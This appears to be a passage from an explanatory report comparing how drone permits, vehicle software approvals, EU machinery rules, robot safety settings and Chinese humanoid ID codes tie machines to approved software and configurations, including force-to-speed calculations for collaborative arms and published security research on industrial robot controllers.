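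If the module consists of separate computers, ARAI requires encryption of at least 128 bits on the link between them. The encryption stops an outsider from altering messages in transit, but it doesn't stop a flight controller from sending false data. A better design would give the protected part of the module its own satellite receiver and a clock that users can't set. An attacker could still transmit false satellite signals, but this takes radio equipment and more effort than editing a file.

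DGCA's guidance manual for remotely piloted aircraft includes firmware hashes in a drone's identity, so in principle changing the firmware changes the identity, and old permits no longer match. This works only if something other than the new firmware computes the hash. In QCI's test, the manufacturer provides the drone ID as a string, and the tool never loads altered firmware to check whether the ID changes.

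The permit has no field for an approved software version either. If the regulator discovered a dangerous bug in version 4.1, it could not issue permits valid only for version 4.2 unless it also tracked which version each drone ID stood for. Some 2026 proposals for robot tokens name a control model, but the permit does not. Sarin and colleagues report that Indian law does not distinguish between fully autonomous and remotely piloted drones. An operator could replace a human pilot with an AI model and apply for the same permit.

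The permit does even less to limit force. It has fields for the payload and its weight, but QCI's guide marks both as unused. A drone carrying a camera and one carrying a tank of pesticide would therefore pass the same checks if they flew in the permitted area at the permitted time.

### Is the permit mandatory?

NPNT began as a condition of registration under DGCA's *Requirements for Operation of Civil Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* (2018), which took effect on 1 December that year. Each application for a UIN had to include a manufacturer's certificate of NPNT compliance. Operators also had to obtain permission through Digital Sky before flying. The main exception was for drones of up to 250 grams flying no higher than 50 feet, indoors or in uncontrolled airspace.

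On 12 March 2021 the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Unmanned Aircraft System Rules, 2021* (2021) required every drone heavier than 250 grams to be equipped to comply with the permit scheme. The hardware and firmware used for compliance had to be "tamper proof", a standard that a Level 0 module could hardly meet. The scheme was in use by May, when the ministry added 166 green zones for compliant drones to an earlier 66, according to Amar Ujala's *बढ़ावा : 166 अतिरिक्त हरित क्षेत्र में ड्रोन उड़ाने की मंजूरी*. In those zones operators only had to report the time and place of each flight through Digital Sky.

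The March rules lasted less than six months. On 25 August 2021 the government replaced them with the Drone Rules, 2021, and SCC Online, a legal news service, noted that the earlier rules had been repealed. According to the official announcement, reproduced in DeshGujarat's *Govt of India announces Drone Rules 2021* (2021), start-ups, academics and users had found the March rules restrictive. The announcement listed NPNT, tracking beacons and geo-fencing as features "to be notified in future", with six months for industry to comply. The National Law Review found that no safety features were mandatory yet, and expected the government to require at least these three soon. QCI's sample permit dates from about five weeks before the new rules.

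Many websites still describe the permit as compulsory. ABP Live's *Want To Fly A Drone in India* said in October 2025 that drones can't fly without clearance through an NPNT app, and Mondaq's *Drone Regulatory Developments In India* listed NPNT as mandatory under the 2021 rules. The guide by Sarin and colleagues says that the government "has the authority" to require NPNT, but a few lines later it says that every drone above the smallest class needs permission through Digital Sky before operating.

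Some of this text appears to have been written under earlier rules and never updated. The second statement in the guide closely matches one that Amar Ujala attributed to DGCA in May 2021, when the March rules still applied. ABP Live gives a registration fee of 1,000 rupees, while Sarin and colleagues give 100 rupees under the current rules. The Mondaq article still lists an operator permit as a requirement, but that permit comes from the 2018 rules.

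The official texts support the view that NPNT is not mandatory. The August 2021 rules make it compulsory only if the government issues a notification, and the later amendments dealt with other matters. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Drone (Amendment) Rules, 2023* (2023) changed only which identity documents applicants for a pilot's certificate could use. In July 2026 a minister summarized the amendments of 2022, 2023 and 2024 for parliament as simplifying pilot certification and easing eligibility, according to The Tribune's *Centre counts drone reforms, says 49,000 remote pilots trained till July 15* (2026). The minister also confirmed that flights in green zones need no prior permission. A separate notification could in theory exist, but none of the websites that call NPNT mandatory cites one.

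Two other duties still apply and are easy to confuse with NPNT. Operators need permission to fly in yellow and red zones, where the airspace is restricted, but their drones don't have to block takeoff without a signed file. Makers seeking certification must meet the Level 0 and Level 1 documents, but a drone with a certified flight module and a well-protected key can still take off without a permit.

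The law may change again. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Draft Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025*, published in September 2025, would ban anyone from making, selling or operating a non-exempt drone without "mandatory safety and security features", and from tampering with those features. The bill defines security features as those that make a drone conspicuous and "ensure authorized manipulation" of it. NPNT would fit that description, but the bill leaves the list of features to later notifications. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Draft Civil Drone (Promotion And Regulation) Bill, 2025*.

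Certification may change sooner. According to Asianet Newsable's *Govt plans next phase of drone reforms, BVLOS certification by 2026* (2026), the aviation minister promised in August 2026 a revised framework by the end of the year, including certification for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. On those flights the pilot can't see the drone cross a boundary, so the authorities would depend much more on the position it reports.

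## Cars and machines approved by software version

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, ties a road vehicle's legal approval to the software it runs. It took effect on 22 January 2021. India's flight permit, by contrast, named a drone, an operator and an area but had no field for an approved software version.

An approval authority tests a sample vehicle and approves the type, and later cars are legal because they match that type. Software updates complicate this, because a carmaker can now change the steering of cars it sold years ago. *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021) states that the regulation's objective is to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with its approval and continues to do so. Zastrow chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international carmakers' association.

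### One number for each regulation

A software identification number, or RXSWIN, links approval to software. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, for example, so the identifier for steering software is the R79SWIN. The carmaker chooses the identifier, which represents all the software that affects whether the vehicle meets that regulation.

The definitions in Regulation 156 are broad enough to cover AI. They count digital data as software, along with instructions, so the weights of a neural network that steers the car would be included. An update can include a change to configuration parameters. If the warehouse arm were a vehicle, a new control model and a higher force limit would both be updates.

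The number is only a label. For each one, the carmaker must keep an auditable register of the relevant software versions before and after an update, with "integrity validation data" for every version. This data can be a hash or a much weaker checksum. CRC-32, a common checksum, catches accidental errors, but an attacker who alters a file can adjust four more bytes so that the checksum stays the same. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-384, a hash. A carmaker that registered only checksums could therefore satisfy the definition and still miss deliberate tampering.

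The number must be easy to read electronically, at least through the diagnostic port that mechanics use. The carmaker must protect the number against unauthorised changes and tell the authority, in confidence, how it does so. The original regulation also allows cars that don't store the number. For these cars, the carmaker must declare the software versions to the authority, renew the declaration at each update, and make the versions readable through the port.

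### When an update needs a new approval

The carmaker makes the first decision. Before it issues an update, it must assess and record whether the change would

- alter any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority relied on in approving it;
- add, alter or enable a function that was absent or switched off at approval;
- mean that the existing test results no longer cover the vehicle;
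- affect another system that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

If the update leads to an extended or new approval, the RXSWIN must change. Otherwise it can stay the same, and the carmaker adds the new software version to the register.

As under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a person has to judge how much a change matters, but here that person works for the company that wants to ship the update. The authority audits the company's update process, certifies it for up to three years, and can ask for its records, which must include each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and whether the company sought approval. A carmaker that wrongly classes an update as minor therefore leaves written evidence of the mistake, but the software may be in thousands of cars before anyone reads it.

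### From 0023 to 0024

Zastrow follows one steering update through the process. The cars on the road have R79SWIN 0023, under approval certificate 00322, extension 00. The carmaker has written new software that affects compliance with the steering regulation.

1. The carmaker submits a new information document listing R79SWIN 0024. The authority extends the approval, and the certificate becomes 00322, extension 01.
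2. The carmaker notifies the approval authorities that 0024 is authorised for cars already on the road.
3. The owner learns that an update is available and decides to install it.
4. The car installs the software through a secured process, and its number changes to 0024. The registration certificate may need updating too.
5. At the next periodic inspection, the authorities can check whether the car's software is authorised.

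Regulation 156 sets further conditions for wireless updates. The car must have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. If updating during a drive could be dangerous, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the update is complete.

Owners decide when to update, so cars with 0023 and 0024 can be on the road together. An inspector therefore needs a list of authorised numbers for each type. If 0023 later proved dangerous, the authority would have to remove it from the list. Otherwise a car that someone had rolled back from 0024 to 0023 would still pass inspection.

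Suppose a month later the carmaker corrects a spelling mistake in a steering error message. The approval doesn't change, so cars with and without the correction both report 0024. The inspector can't tell them apart by the number, although the two versions have different hashes in the carmaker's register.

### The 01 series of amendments

The original regulation made the software identification number optional for carmakers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024), from a website that indexes UN documents on vehicle rules, summarizes an April 2024 draft that would have made it mandatory. The draft would have let countries phase out first registrations of vehicles without the number by 2028.

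In June 2025 the UN working party on automated vehicles considered competing texts from France and OICA and adopted a revised version of the French one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025). Its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, approved the changes to Regulation 156 that November as the "01 series of amendments". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records 42 votes in favour and none against. According to the European Commission (2025), such amendments take effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months. An amendment to another regulation, approved at the same session, took effect on 4 June 2026.

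The vote did not settle how widely the RXSWIN requirement applies. One paper submitted to the UN task force on software updates interprets the 01 series as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that the carmaker assesses during an update, unless the carmaker plans no updates for that system. On this reading, a carmaker whose braking update might affect the steering would need an RXSWIN for both systems. The paper also proposes deleting the duty to redeclare software versions at each update, because carmakers would declare them under the individual regulations anyway. That would avoid duplicate paperwork, but if those declarations are less up to date, an authority could compare a car with an old list.

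GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to write software identification into thirteen individual regulations, including those on steering, braking and automated lane-keeping. The approval form for steering would give the R79SWIN and state whether the car stores it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OICA's representative doubted that this would add anything and warned of circular references with Regulation 156. France's representative replied that the World Forum had asked for the work, though without setting a deadline. The circularity looks like a drafting problem, but if the approval form omits the number, an inspector might have to rely on the carmaker to say which numbers are valid.

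GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* lists later revisions to the plan. One would remove a proposed requirement that automated lane-keeping and driver assistance systems comply with the 01 series or later. These systems are a car's closest equivalent to a robot's control model because their software steers the car or helps to steer it. In September 2026 the working party asked for a set of amendments to the plan to be resubmitted as an official document at its next session.

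Countries also disagree about who should audit the carmaker. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a company's update process and another had approved its vehicles, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that one authority do both. The UK submitted a response warning of "huge consequences" for carmakers that use several authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When the roles are split, the authority that approves the vehicles must trust a register it never audited, much like a relying party that accepts results from a verifier it didn't choose.

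### What an inspector learns from the number

An inspector who plugs into the diagnostic port and reads 0024 can check only that

number reported by the car ∈ authorised numbers for that type.

The car's own software produces that answer. If a tuning shop rewrote the steering software and left the number alone, the car would still report 0024. Protecting the number against changes doesn't help, because the shop has no reason to change it. Better protection could make things worse by giving the inspector more confidence in a number that no longer matched the software.

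With attestation, the inspector's tool would send a nonce, and a security chip in the car would sign it together with hashes of the steering software. The check would then be

signature valid AND nonce fresh AND measured hash ∈ hashes registered for 0024.

Regulation 156 already provides for much of the reference data, as long as the carmaker registers hashes and not just checksums. Authorities can ask for the register, and the regulation lists periodic inspection as one of the purposes. It doesn't require a signed measurement from the car. The carmaker must have a process for verifying that the software versions on a component match the RXSWIN, but the regulation doesn't specify how the check works, how often to run it, or whether an inspector can run it.

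The register also needs a reliable link to the vehicle the authority tested. A September 2025 proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025), would require test reports to identify the software on the test vehicle. Without that information, an inspector could prove that a car runs version 4.2 without knowing whether anyone had tested that version.

The number can still reveal honest mistakes, such as a missed recall update or a garage fitting a replacement steering unit that has old software, provided the unit reports its version correctly. Such mistakes may well be more common than deliberate tampering.

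### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, the warehouse arm will come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, rather than the rules for road vehicles. The regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Some older guides give the date as 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as a table from IBF Solutions shows.

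The EU has already amended the Machinery Regulation, although the regulation doesn't apply yet. One amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the requirements were moved because applying both laws together might create overlaps. A further proposal, on digital paperwork and common specifications, reached the committee stage in February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026).

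The rules on software evidence are in Annex III, sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. In the 2023 text, they require the following records.

| Subject | What the machine must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Software it needs to operate safely | Identify it and show the information in an easily accessible form | At all times |
| Interventions in its software, and changes to software or configuration | Collect evidence, whether the intervention was legitimate or not | Section 1.1.9 sets no period |
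| Intervention data, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Keep a tracing log | Five years after the upload |
| Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour | Record data on the decision-making process | One year after collection |

The second row covers configuration. India's permit left this out, and the RXSWIN covers it only where it affects an approval. If a contractor raises the arm's force limit, the arm must collect evidence of the change even if the contractor was authorized to make it.

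If a separate safety controller enforces the force limit, the arm's maker could argue that the control model isn't safety software and that the arm doesn't need it to operate safely. The model might then be missing from both the list of identified software and the five-year version log. Section 1.1.9 covers any modification of the installed software, so replacing the model should still leave evidence. An investigator might learn that someone changed the model on 3 May, but not which model replaced it.

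The five-year period also starts on the day of the upload, not on the last day of use. If the owner installs safety software in March 2027, the duty to keep that log entry ends in March 2032, even if the arm runs the same version for another ten years. The arm must still be able to identify its current software, but the record of when the owner installed it may be gone.

The machine keeps both logs "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. An injured worker couldn't rely on these provisions alone to demand the data, and if the injury came to light after fourteen months, the decision data might no longer exist.

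### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation sets requirements for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour that is foreseeable at the time of sale.

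Section 1.2.1 also restricts what learning may change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. For example, a robot arm could learn a faster way to stack crates, but it could not raise the safety limit on its force.

A version log is poorly suited to a machine whose model learns on the job, because the model can change without an upload. The one-year decision record may help explain an accident, but it covers the safety system's decisions and not necessarily those of the model that chose the movement.

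### Stopping an unapproved version

Most of these rules make an unapproved version traceable but don't stop it from running, though each regulation has one provision that comes closer to blocking it.

Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates so as to "reasonably prevent" invalid ones. A carmaker would normally do this with digital signatures, which would block an update from a stranger but not an unapproved update from the carmaker, which holds the signing key. Unlike India's permits, which had a government signature but no software version, UN approvals specify the version but give the car no government signature to check. If the authority signed the hash of each approved version, the car could refuse to install anything not signed by both the authority and the carmaker. Regulation 156 does not require this, and the carmaker would have to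 send the authority every update, even one that only corrected spelling.

The Machinery Regulation's closest provision is the one on settings. If the arm's safety limit near people is 80 newtons, and 200 would endanger them, the control system must prevent an operator from setting 200. Recording the attempt isn't enough. The regulation leaves the method to the manufacturer, who could use anything from a password on a settings menu to a limit fixed in a separate safety controller. Those two methods would differ greatly in how well they resist a determined contractor.

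The records also need protection. Section 1.1.9 requires software and data critical to compliance to be adequately protected against corruption, but it doesn't require signed log entries or a copy outside the machine. An intruder with full control of the arm's computer might delete evidence of the intrusion. Hash-linked logs like those on Indian drones would make the deletion easier to notice if someone else held a recent copy.

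Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who openly installs a different control model must carry out a new conformity assessment before putting the machine into service if the change is a substantial modification. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it calls for significant new protective measures. Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 don't require the arm to check for that assessment before it starts.

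## Force limits on collaborative robot arms

A collaborative robot arm works beside people without a cage, so its owner has to assume that it will sometimes hit someone. The owner sets limits on its force and speed, and a safety controller enforces them. The EU Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers choose how to stop operators from setting dangerous limits. Arms from Universal Robots protect these settings with a password and display a short code that changes whenever the settings change.

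### The safety controller

The safety controller on Universal Robots arms has its own Safety Control Board and firmware, according to the company's support page *C203 PolyScope detected a mismatch*. A controller of this kind monitors force, speed and position, and stops the arm if any of them passes its limit. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, explains that monitoring force alone is normally not enough because the arm takes time to stop, so the controller must also monitor its speed. It must also restrict the arm's position, for example to keep it away from heads and necks.

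Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* rates each of the arm's safety functions at Performance Level d, category 3, under the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. Level d is the second highest of five levels and allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Category 3 means that a single fault, such as a broken sensor, doesn't disable the function. These ratings cover faults and don't show how well the arm would resist someone who logs in and raises the force limit.

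The separate safety controller is a good defence against a swapped model. If a contractor loads a control model that requests two metres per second on an arm limited to 0.4, the controller still stops the arm from going faster than 0.4, and nobody has to hash the model for this to work. The weak point is the limit itself, because the controller enforces whatever number is in its settings. Universal Robots warns that settings different from those in the owner's risk assessment can leave people exposed to hazards. A password keeps out passers-by, but if six technicians share it, it doesn't show which of them changed the limit.

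### The safety checksum

The operator's screen shows a code called the safety checksum. The owner's safety engineer can write down the code after finishing the risk assessment, and staff can compare it with the screen at the start of each shift. If someone has raised the force limit overnight, the code should be different.

The checksum covers only the arm's own safety settings. In the company forum thread *Get safety configuration unique identifier via script*, a customer asked whether it would change if someone reconfigured an external safety device such as an area scanner. The answer was no, because the arm doesn't read external devices' settings. Suppose the warehouse arm slows down when a scanner detects a person within two metres. A technician could reduce that distance to 20 centimetres without changing the arm's checksum. Replacing the control model or fitting a sharper gripper wouldn't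 change it either, as long as the safety settings stayed the same.

The checksum summarizes the arm's settings but is not a digital signature. An older forum thread, *Safety Checksum*, describes it as four bytes that the arm sends over a network interface, while common digital signatures take 64 bytes or more. The checksum depends only on the settings, so two arms with identical settings should show the same one, and it can't identify a particular arm.

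The arm's four-byte checksum, like the checksums in a carmaker's register, is better at catching mistakes than tampering. It has about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer could try that many in well under a day. Someone who knew how the arm computes the checksum could raise the force limit and then adjust an unimportant setting, such as the exact position of a virtual wall, until the checksum matched the original.

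Staff may also compare only part of the checksum. On older software, according to *Safety Checksum icon*, the screen shows part of it as four characters and the rest as background colours. A technician who writes down only the characters records half of the checksum, and four hexadecimal characters have only 65,536 combinations. Software version 5.12 introduced a new format, but according to the release notes on the product-information site devicebase, an older installation keeps the old format until someone changes its safety settings. Two arms with the same limits could therefore display different codes.

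A machine can compare checksums more reliably than a person glancing at a screen. Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* describes an add-on that lets external hardware monitor the checksum. A production line's controller could then stop the line if the checksum changed. But the checksum is unsigned, so without attestation the controller couldn't tell a genuine value from a copied one.

### From a tolerable force to a speed limit

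ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), limits how hard a robot may touch a person. Of its four ways for people and robots to share a workspace, only "power and force limiting" allows physical contact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits to a study in which University of Mainz researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The specification allows at least twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second as in longer ones, except on the skull, forehead and face.

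The limits mark the onset of pain, which comes before injury, so they include a safety margin. According to the specification, however, they are based on a small amount of data. From 2015 to 2019, Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested impacts and pinching on more than 100 people and calculated force and pressure limits for all 29 places on the body, for both slow and brief contacts.

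To convert a force limit into a speed limit for the arm, the specification models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass m_R and moves at speed v. The body part it hits has effective mass m_H and is at rest, and the flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k.

As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the person speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, v*. Conservation of momentum gives

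m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × v*.

At that moment, the moving masses have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is stored in the flesh:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R).

A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/(2k). If F is the highest permitted force, the stored energy must not exceed that amount, so ½ μ v² ≤ F²/(2k), or

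v ≤ F / √(μk).

The specification reaches the same formula by assuming that the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because any bounce happens after the force has peaked.

Suppose the warehouse arm may hit a worker's chest with up to 280 newtons, the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and the worker's effective mass is 40 kilograms. Under the specification, the robot's effective mass is its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 30 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram payload has an effective mass of 20 kilograms. This gives a reduced mass μ of 13.3 kilograms and a speed limit of about 0.485 metres per second, about the pace of a slow walk.

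The three figures for the worker are assumed but realistic. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a much lighter arm, the Franka Emika Panda, with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms. Their chest limit works out at about 0.88 metres per second. For the same arm, the formula with the assumed figures gives 0.80 metres per second, which is slightly more cautious.

The same model shows why the controller must limit speed before contact. In the warehouse example, the chest compresses by 11 millimetres, and the force peaks 36 milliseconds after the arm touches the worker. A controller that reacted only after contact would have to detect the collision and slow 20 kilograms of machinery in under 36 milliseconds.

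### Tool, payload and body region

If the arm picks up a 25-kilogram crate instead of a 5-kilogram one, its effective mass rises from 20 to 40 kilograms and the speed limit falls to about 0.40 metres per second. The table shows this case and others, including a sharp edge, for which the assumed pressure limit is 200 newtons per square centimetre.

| Situation | Robot's effective mass | Permitted force | Speed limit |
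|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg payload, worker free to move | 20 kg | 280 N | 0.485 m/s |
| 25 kg payload, worker free to move | 40 kg | 280 N | 0.40 m/s |
| 5 kg payload, worker pinned against a shelf | 20 kg | 140 N | 0.20 m/s |
| 25 kg payload, worker pinned against a shelf | 40 kg | 140 N | 0.14 m/s |
| 5 kg payload with a sharp edge of 0.1 cm², worker free to move | 20 kg | 20 N | 0.035 m/s |

When a worker is pinned, the arm can keep pressing, so the lower force limit for slow contact applies. The worker also can't move back with the blow, so μ equals the robot's whole effective mass. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force in this situation but leaves the masses unchanged. In the first pinned case, that would allow 0.24 metres per second instead of 0.20, and they conclude that this method may underestimate the risk.

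The sharp edge has the largest effect because it concentrates the force on a small area. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that in 2016 Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked a safety conference whether a force-limited robot is acceptable if it handles a knife. At 0.035 metres per second, the arm would take almost half a minute to cross one metre, so in practice an owner would cover the blade or keep people away.

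The speed limit also depends on which part of the body the arm might hit. For the Panda, Zanella and colleagues found an average limit of 1.55 metres per second for the chest and 0.22 for the face. If the robot can't tell where people are, it has to treat every contact as a blow to the face. With the specification's estimate of the robot's mass, the limit is then about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the arm could pin someone. A worker who kneels to pick up a dropped label can put their face where an owner may have assumed the arm could reach only people's chests.

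A statement such as "this arm is limited to 280 newtons" is therefore incomplete. The approved configuration has to include at least

- the force and speed limits in the safety controller;
- the tool, including its shape and any padding;
- the maximum payload;
- the area the arm may enter, and which parts of the body it could hit there;
- the settings of any scanner that the limits depend on.

The owner could hash this whole list and compare the hash with an approved value, but the hash covers only what someone entered. If the settings specify a 5-kilogram payload and the gripper is holding 25 kilograms, the hash would still match, yet the arm may move at 0.485 metres per second and hit the worker with about 343 newtons, over a fifth more than the limit. To catch this error, the safety controller would have to measure the load, for instance by estimating it from the torque in the joints.

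The object an arm holds matters more when an AI model controls the arm. A conventional program may lift the same part all day, so an engineer can assess that part in advance. A model that follows spoken instructions might pick up a box cutter because someone asked for it. The safety controller would still hold the arm to the speed the engineer had calculated for a padded gripper.

Even with a complete list, the calculation is somewhat uncertain. The arm's effective mass changes with its posture, and Zanella and colleagues report that the specification's estimate is often too cautious but can miss a hazard in some postures. The human figures are approximations too. The specification assigns a thigh weighing about 10 kilograms an effective mass of 75 kilograms because a standing person can't pull their leg out of the way. Owners therefore have to test the real arm. A DGUV guideline calls for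 measuring its impact and adjusting the results for the stiffness of each body region. A new tool would mean repeating those measurements.

### How researchers altered a robot's settings

The formula is useful only if the settings stay as the engineer left them. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) showed how an attacker could change them. The researchers studied a caged arm from the manufacturer ABB and found flaws that gave an attacker on the network full control of the arm's main computer without a valid password.

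Some files that governed the arm's movement and safety were encrypted, but an attacker could work out the key from the files' names and contents and the firmware. The researchers halved one control value for the first joint, and the arm strayed from a straight line by less than 2 millimetres. An operator could miss an error that small, but it could ruin a precisely machined part. The researchers also prepared false calibration values but didn't run them on the arm. A technician who normally operated the arm confirmed that the values would have been destructive.

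The researchers warned that false data about the tool or the workpiece could make an arm exceed its force limit. This is the payload problem, except that someone enters the wrong weight on purpose.

They also altered the handheld control screen. It showed the motors off and the arm in manual mode when the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode, so an operator might have walked up to the arm believing it was safe. A similar attack on another make of robot could display the old safety checksum while the arm ran with a new, higher limit. Universal Robots' operator software continuously checks that the safety settings on the screen match the ones in use, which catches a display fault, but an attacker who replaced that software could remove the check.

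The ABB arm's emergency-stop circuits weren't open to such changes. They were on a separate board, made mostly of simple electronics and relays, that users couldn't reprogram, so an operator who noticed something wrong could still stop the arm. The researchers also found signs that software alone could switch ABB's YuMi, a collaborative model, between manual and automatic mode, but they didn't have a YuMi to test.

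ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws, but the main recommendation still applies. Quarta and colleagues proposed that robots accept only signed configuration files, and that each customer be able to sign files only for its own robots. An intruder who could write to the arm's storage would then also need the customer's signing key to raise the force limit.

Legitimate changes are common, so the signing process has to be quick. In the same team's survey of 20 robotics researchers and practitioners, 60% had customised their robots' safety measures and about 30% found the default ones too limiting for some uses. If a signature for a new gripper takes a week, someone will probably look for a way around the process.

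### What changed in 2025

Quarta and colleagues found that none of the industrial robot standards of the time explicitly dealt with cyberattacks. The main one, ISO 10218, now does in its third edition, which ISO published in February 2025 as *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who install robots and build the workspaces around them. The new edition also includes the collaborative robot requirements of ISO/TS 15066, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025).

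Zanella and colleagues explain that Part 2 now describes only applications as collaborative, rather than robots themselves. An application is the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. The change makes sense because the same arm may be safe at 0.485 metres per second with a padded gripper and dangerous at a tenth of that speed with a blade. A manufacturer's certificate for the arm therefore can't show whether a particular installation is safe.

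Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Part 1 also divides robots into two classes and specifies a test of the maximum force Class I robots can exert. The test gives buyers a measured maximum force for the arm, but the integrator still has to assess the tool and the payload.

The new requirements cover cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to the list of changes published by ANSI, the American standards body. That scope clearly includes an intruder raising a force limit, but may not include one copying a production program. WSPS's *New ISO 10218:2025*, a training session from a Canadian workplace safety organisation, lists cybersecurity threat assessments among the new edition's key topics. For the warehouse arm, such an assessment should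 establish who can reach the safety settings over the network, who knows the password, and whether anyone would notice a change.

An assessment can find a weak password or an unsigned settings file, but someone still has to fix it. Robots stay in service for a long time, and Quarta and colleagues observed that owners often put off updates for fear of stopping production. Arms designed under the 2011 edition will probably work beside people for years, with whatever protection their settings had when they left the factory.

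## China's humanoid identity codes and the Unitree G1 flaw

China's identity code for humanoid robots stays with one machine from manufacture to scrapping, whatever software the machine runs. The safety checksum on a Universal Robots arm, by contrast, changes with the arm's settings and can't identify the arm. On 22 May 2026 a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a national platform for the humanoid codes, along with a specification for managing humanoids throughout their lifecycle.

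Robot makers have a lot of influence on the committee. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, counts 76 members, more than half of them from companies, all of which are Chinese-owned. One deputy chairman is Wang Xingxing of Unitree, according to SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026). Unitree is one of the world's largest makers of legged robots. It sold more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*.

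### Twenty-nine characters

Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the layout of the code.

| Characters | Length | What they identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | Country |
| 3–6 | 4 | Manufacturer |
| 7–12 | 6 | Product model |
| 13–29 | 17 | The individual robot (serial number) |

Many reports call these characters digits, but an earlier pilot in Hubei province also used letters, according to Humanoid Guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot*. Even with digits alone, 17 places allow 10¹⁷ serial numbers for each model, so no maker will run out.

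Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes a passer-by scanning a robot's code with a phone to see its maker, model and production date. Anyone who can scan the code can also print a copy and stick it on another robot, however long the code is.

By launch day the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models, from more than 100 companies, according to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026). Makers worldwide shipped only about 17,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*, so the registry probably also includes robots from other years.

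The scheme covers two-legged humanoids, as Jiang explains in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*. It does not cover robot dogs, although Unitree sold about 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, more than three times its humanoid sales.

### What the registry records

The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* says the code itself contains hardware specifications, AI capability level and software training history. Twenty-nine characters can't hold all that, so any such data must be in the platform's record for each robot. The article also lists live data on joint wear, battery condition and precision of movement. Biometric Update has a similar list, but takes it from a LinkedIn article.

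Chinese officials have described more basic duties, several of which 周 (2026) lists in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, a report for the news agency Xinhua. Every humanoid sold or used in China must have an entry in the product information system. A service company needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then relink the robot to its code and retest it. Before a robot is recycled, its data must be erased and all its links to accounts and systems removed. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) adds that manufacturers must recall robots with common defects and that nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

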